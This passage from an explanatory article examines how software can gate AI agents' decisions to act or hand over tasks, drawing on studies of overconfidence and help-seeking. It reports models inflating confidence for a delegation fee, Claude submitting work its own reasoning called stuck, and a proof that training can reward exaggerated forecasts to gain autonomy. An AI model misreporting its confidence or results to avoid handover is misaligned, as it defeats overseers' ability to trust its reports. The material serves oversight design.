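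The researchers also removed the accuracy figures and used each model's choices to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and kind of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against an actual 78%, but only because large errors, ranging from 38 points too low to 27 points too high, canceled out.

They then restored the accuracy figures and told two models that an error was four times as bad as handing over, which puts the threshold at 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that followed the rule.

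| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, costs not stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning, costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on a kind of prediction it hadn't trained on. But when the prompt no longer gave the accuracy, the score fell to about 84% because the model used a made-up accuracy in the calculation. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to forecast its own success.

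Models can also ask for help when doing so guarantees a lower score. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open models either answer a question themselves or consult an expert for a deduction in points. A right answer earned 1 point. At the largest deduction, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own would have scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of the questions.

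These seven models could nearly always identify the larger of two numbers, but when given the accuracies and costs, they chose the better option in only 58.5% to 69.0% of numerical problems. That share rose to between 83.4% and 99.7% when the prompt gave the expected score of each option. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and worked without extended reasoning. In a wider test that included some proprietary models, 16 of 46 models still consulted the expert on more than half of the questions when the price was highest.

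*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes the opposite mistake. Models rarely declined to answer even as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, although their stated confidence remained just as informative. They would have scored better if someone else had applied the right threshold to that confidence.

These results suggest software should apply the handover threshold even when the agent makes the forecast. In another experiment, You and colleagues kept every answer fixed and changed only what decided whether to use the model's answer or the expert's. An outside rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices.

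Moving the threshold into software doesn't improve the forecast. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's confidence predicted whether it would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A gate that uses stated confidence could therefore approve many of the mistakes the model would have made without the gate.

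### Problems the agent doesn't notice

An agent can't lower its forecast because of a problem it hasn't noticed. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 database and software tasks. In each task, they removed or obscured three to five pieces of information, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. The agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing information. The agents passed 75% to 89% of the tasks when given all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask, counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

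| | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop looks especially steep because the benchmark requires an agent to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four only 13% of the time. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks, the best result of any model, but only 35% in software tasks.

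Many gaps also became visible only during the work. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A handover rule based only on a forecast made at the start would miss most of these gaps.

The models failed in different ways, and a gate based on self-forecasts would probably help with only some of these failures. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, so their forecasts would probably have stayed high. Claude sometimes did. In 45% of what Trinh and colleagues class as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. If Claude's forecast had reflected that reasoning, software could have stopped the submission. An outside evaluator with the same incomplete instructions might miss the gaps too, unless its record showed that requests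 this vague usually fail.

Training can improve this skill. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions, and it then asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) gives an extreme example of misplaced confidence from a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. It captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of them was. A rule that let the agent act whenever its own forecast was at least 50% would have approved all 62 captures.

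The example is weaker evidence about current agents than that figure suggests. This model was the worst calibrated of 15 on another benchmark, and other models and settings did better, from 2 right out of 14 to 4 out of 8. The probabilities were also about a hidden fact in the game, not success at a task. No predictor that Joshi tested reliably did better than giving every piece the same chance, so the model could hardly have been expected to find the royal piece. Its mistake was to be confident when the evidence supported only a low probability.

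### When a high forecast brings autonomy

A gate may also give the agent a reason to exaggerate. Damani and colleagues used a reward of success minus the forecast's squared error, which favors honest forecasts because the reward for success doesn't depend on the forecast. With a gate, the agent can earn the reward for success only if its forecast is high enough to let it act.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, work out when exaggeration pays. Suppose training penalizes the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance p, and separately rewards the agent for acting. With a threshold of 0.8, an agent whose true chance is lower does better by forecasting 0.8 whenever

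reward for acting > weight on calibration × (0.8 − p)²

Suppose an agent may act only if it forecasts at least a 0.8 chance of success, and its true chance, p, is 0.5. Exaggerating to 0.8 adds 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap, to its expected calibration penalty before weighting. An honest forecast therefore earns more reward only if the weight on calibration is at least about 11 times the reward for acting. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the weight is 1 and acting earns p on average, so the agent would gain by exaggerating whenever its true chance is between about 28% and the 80% threshold.

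All of those tasks would get a forecast of exactly 0.8, so even after recalibration the gate could not separate tasks with a 30% chance of success from those with an 80% chance. Small exaggerations are also hard to detect, because halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of results needed to find it.

The proof applies to training that rewards both calibration and autonomy, but it doesn't show that developers train agents this way. It also doesn't require the agent to intend any deception, because training can push forecasts upward by reinforcing the ones that received more reward.

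The calculation also assumes that training scores every forecast, but nobody sees how the agent would have done on the tasks it had to hand over. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honesty when a forecast determines which action is taken and only that action's result is visible. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, designed scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision. Such a rule has to offset what the expert gains from a favorable decision, and that gain would be difficult to measure for a trained model.

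Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, tested whether a language model exaggerates when it has a reason to. The model played an agent that earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it, and the prompt included the agent's true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that, according to the prompt, it would probably fail.

The researchers then used real math questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances. These are the results with and without the game:

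| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Mean confidence on right answers minus mean on wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

In the version with known chances, a user who trusted the model would lose an estimated 68% of the possible gains from delegation because of its exaggeration. About 71% of that loss came from missing information, which even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated couldn't recover. The experiment gave the model an explicit financial motive, so it doesn't show that commercial agents exaggerate. But a developer who rewards agents for finishing tasks without interruption could create a similar incentive by accident.

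One remedy is to reward the decision instead of the forecast. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and scoring answers so that guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when confidence is above that threshold. For a threshold of 0.8, a right answer could earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −4. Lovén and colleagues suggest taking the forecast from a separate evaluator that gains nothing from letting the agent act.

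### Four designs for the gate

The agent's own forecast is cheap and sometimes informative, but one misunderstanding can spoil both the work and the forecast, and using it as a gate may make it less honest. There are four ways to build the gate:

| Gate | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-forecast alone | One query | Overconfidence lets through too many tasks |
| Recalibrated self-forecast | Past results on similar tasks | It can't separate tasks that the agent rates alike |
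| Outside evaluator alone | A record of results or another model | It lacks anything that only the agent knows |
| Both combined | Both forecasts for the same past tasks | It takes the most data, and both may miss the same problem |

A raw self-forecast is acceptable when errors do little harm. If an error carried a loss of 2.5 and handing over a loss of 2, the threshold for acting would be a 0.2 chance of success, and even the agent that always forecasts 0.85 and succeeds 35% of the time would be right to act.

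If the agent's past results are on record, recalibrating its forecasts is an obvious improvement. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a recalibration method that keeps updating while the gate is in use and works even if higher confidence doesn't mean higher accuracy. However, the record gains no new results on the kinds of task the gate always hands over, so it might never show that a new version of the agent has improved at them. Letting the agent attempt a small random share of those tasks, and having someone check the results, would solve this.

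*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that decided for itself when to get help with an outside gate that learned from experience to score each task and the agent's first answer. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, table queries, household planning and math. In all four, the gate called for help far less often than the agent did and missed a similar or smaller share of the cases where help would have mattered. The gate also called for help at random on some tasks it would otherwise have left to the agent, which showed how often it was missing such cases.

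Their gate estimates whether help would improve the result, which isn't the same as whether the agent will fail. In Shaikh's test on Python tasks, the larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed. A perfect forecast of the smaller model's failures would have handed over all 97, and 44% of those would have been wasted. A better rule compares the two chances of success:

hand over if (q − p) × cost of an error > cost of handing over

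If a failure costs 10 and a handover costs 2, handing over is worthwhile only when the helper's chance of success is more than 20 percentage points higher than the agent's. An outside evaluator with records for both is better placed to judge this than an agent that knows little about the helper.

The cost of handing over can also change from hour to hour. Turan (2026) points out in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that human attention is limited and every request for approval uses some of it. If a long queue of requests raises the cost of handing over from 2 to 4, the threshold should fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Software that manages the queue can make that adjustment, but an agent working on a single task usually can't because it doesn't see the queue.

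A regression can combine the two forecasts, or the gate can require both to be above the threshold. Requiring both is safer when the agent may have an incentive to exaggerate, because a high self-forecast then can't override a low forecast from the outside evaluator, though a low self-forecast can still stop a run. Using the self-forecast only as a veto makes the most sense when errors would be serious, but it doesn't help if both forecasters overlook the same problem.

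### Testing whether the self-forecast adds anything

Combining the forecasts is worthwhile only if the agent's contains information that the outsider's lacks. Comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether it does, because even a less accurate forecast may contain information that the other lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) tests whether emergency-room doctors assessing patients with internal bleeding use information that isn't in a computed risk score, and argues that experts can be useful alongside an algorithm that outperforms them.

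The same question about an agent can be put to a regression on past tasks:

log-odds of success = a + b × log-odds of the outside forecast + c × log-odds of the self-forecast

Researchers can fit this model with and without the last term, the agent's self-forecast, and compare the two versions on new tasks. If the version with the self-forecast has a better Brier score, the agent is adding information. The outside forecast should already use everything in the record, so that the agent gets no credit for cues that outside evaluators can also see.

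A simpler check is to find pairs of tasks with nearly the same outside forecast, where the agent succeeded at one and failed at the other. If the self-forecast adds nothing, it will be higher for the successful task in about half of these pairs. If the real share is 60%, about 200 such pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When about half of all tasks succeed, about half of the matched pairs will have different outcomes, so the check needs about 400 matched pairs, or roughly 800 tasks.

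You et al. ran a related test on trivia questions. They replaced the model's confidence in each answer with its overall accuracy on earlier questions. The outside rule then gained 0.185 to 0.276 points per question over the models' own choices, compared with 0.180 to 0.273 when it used the individual confidences. Confidence in particular answers therefore added nothing to a forecast based only on overall accuracy. However, the models were fairly small, and one had the same recalibrated confidence for every question, so results could differ for a strong coding agent.

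Even a more informative forecast may not change any decisions. Suppose the costs are 2 and 10 again and the outsider gives a group of tasks a 50% chance. If the self-forecast correctly splits the group into halves with 60% and 40% chances, the gate still hands over every task. If the outsider's forecast is 75% and the self-forecast correctly splits the group into halves with 85% and 65% chances, the agent can take on the better half, and the average cost falls from 2 to 1.75. The self-forecast is therefore most useful for tasks where the outside forecast is close to the threshold.
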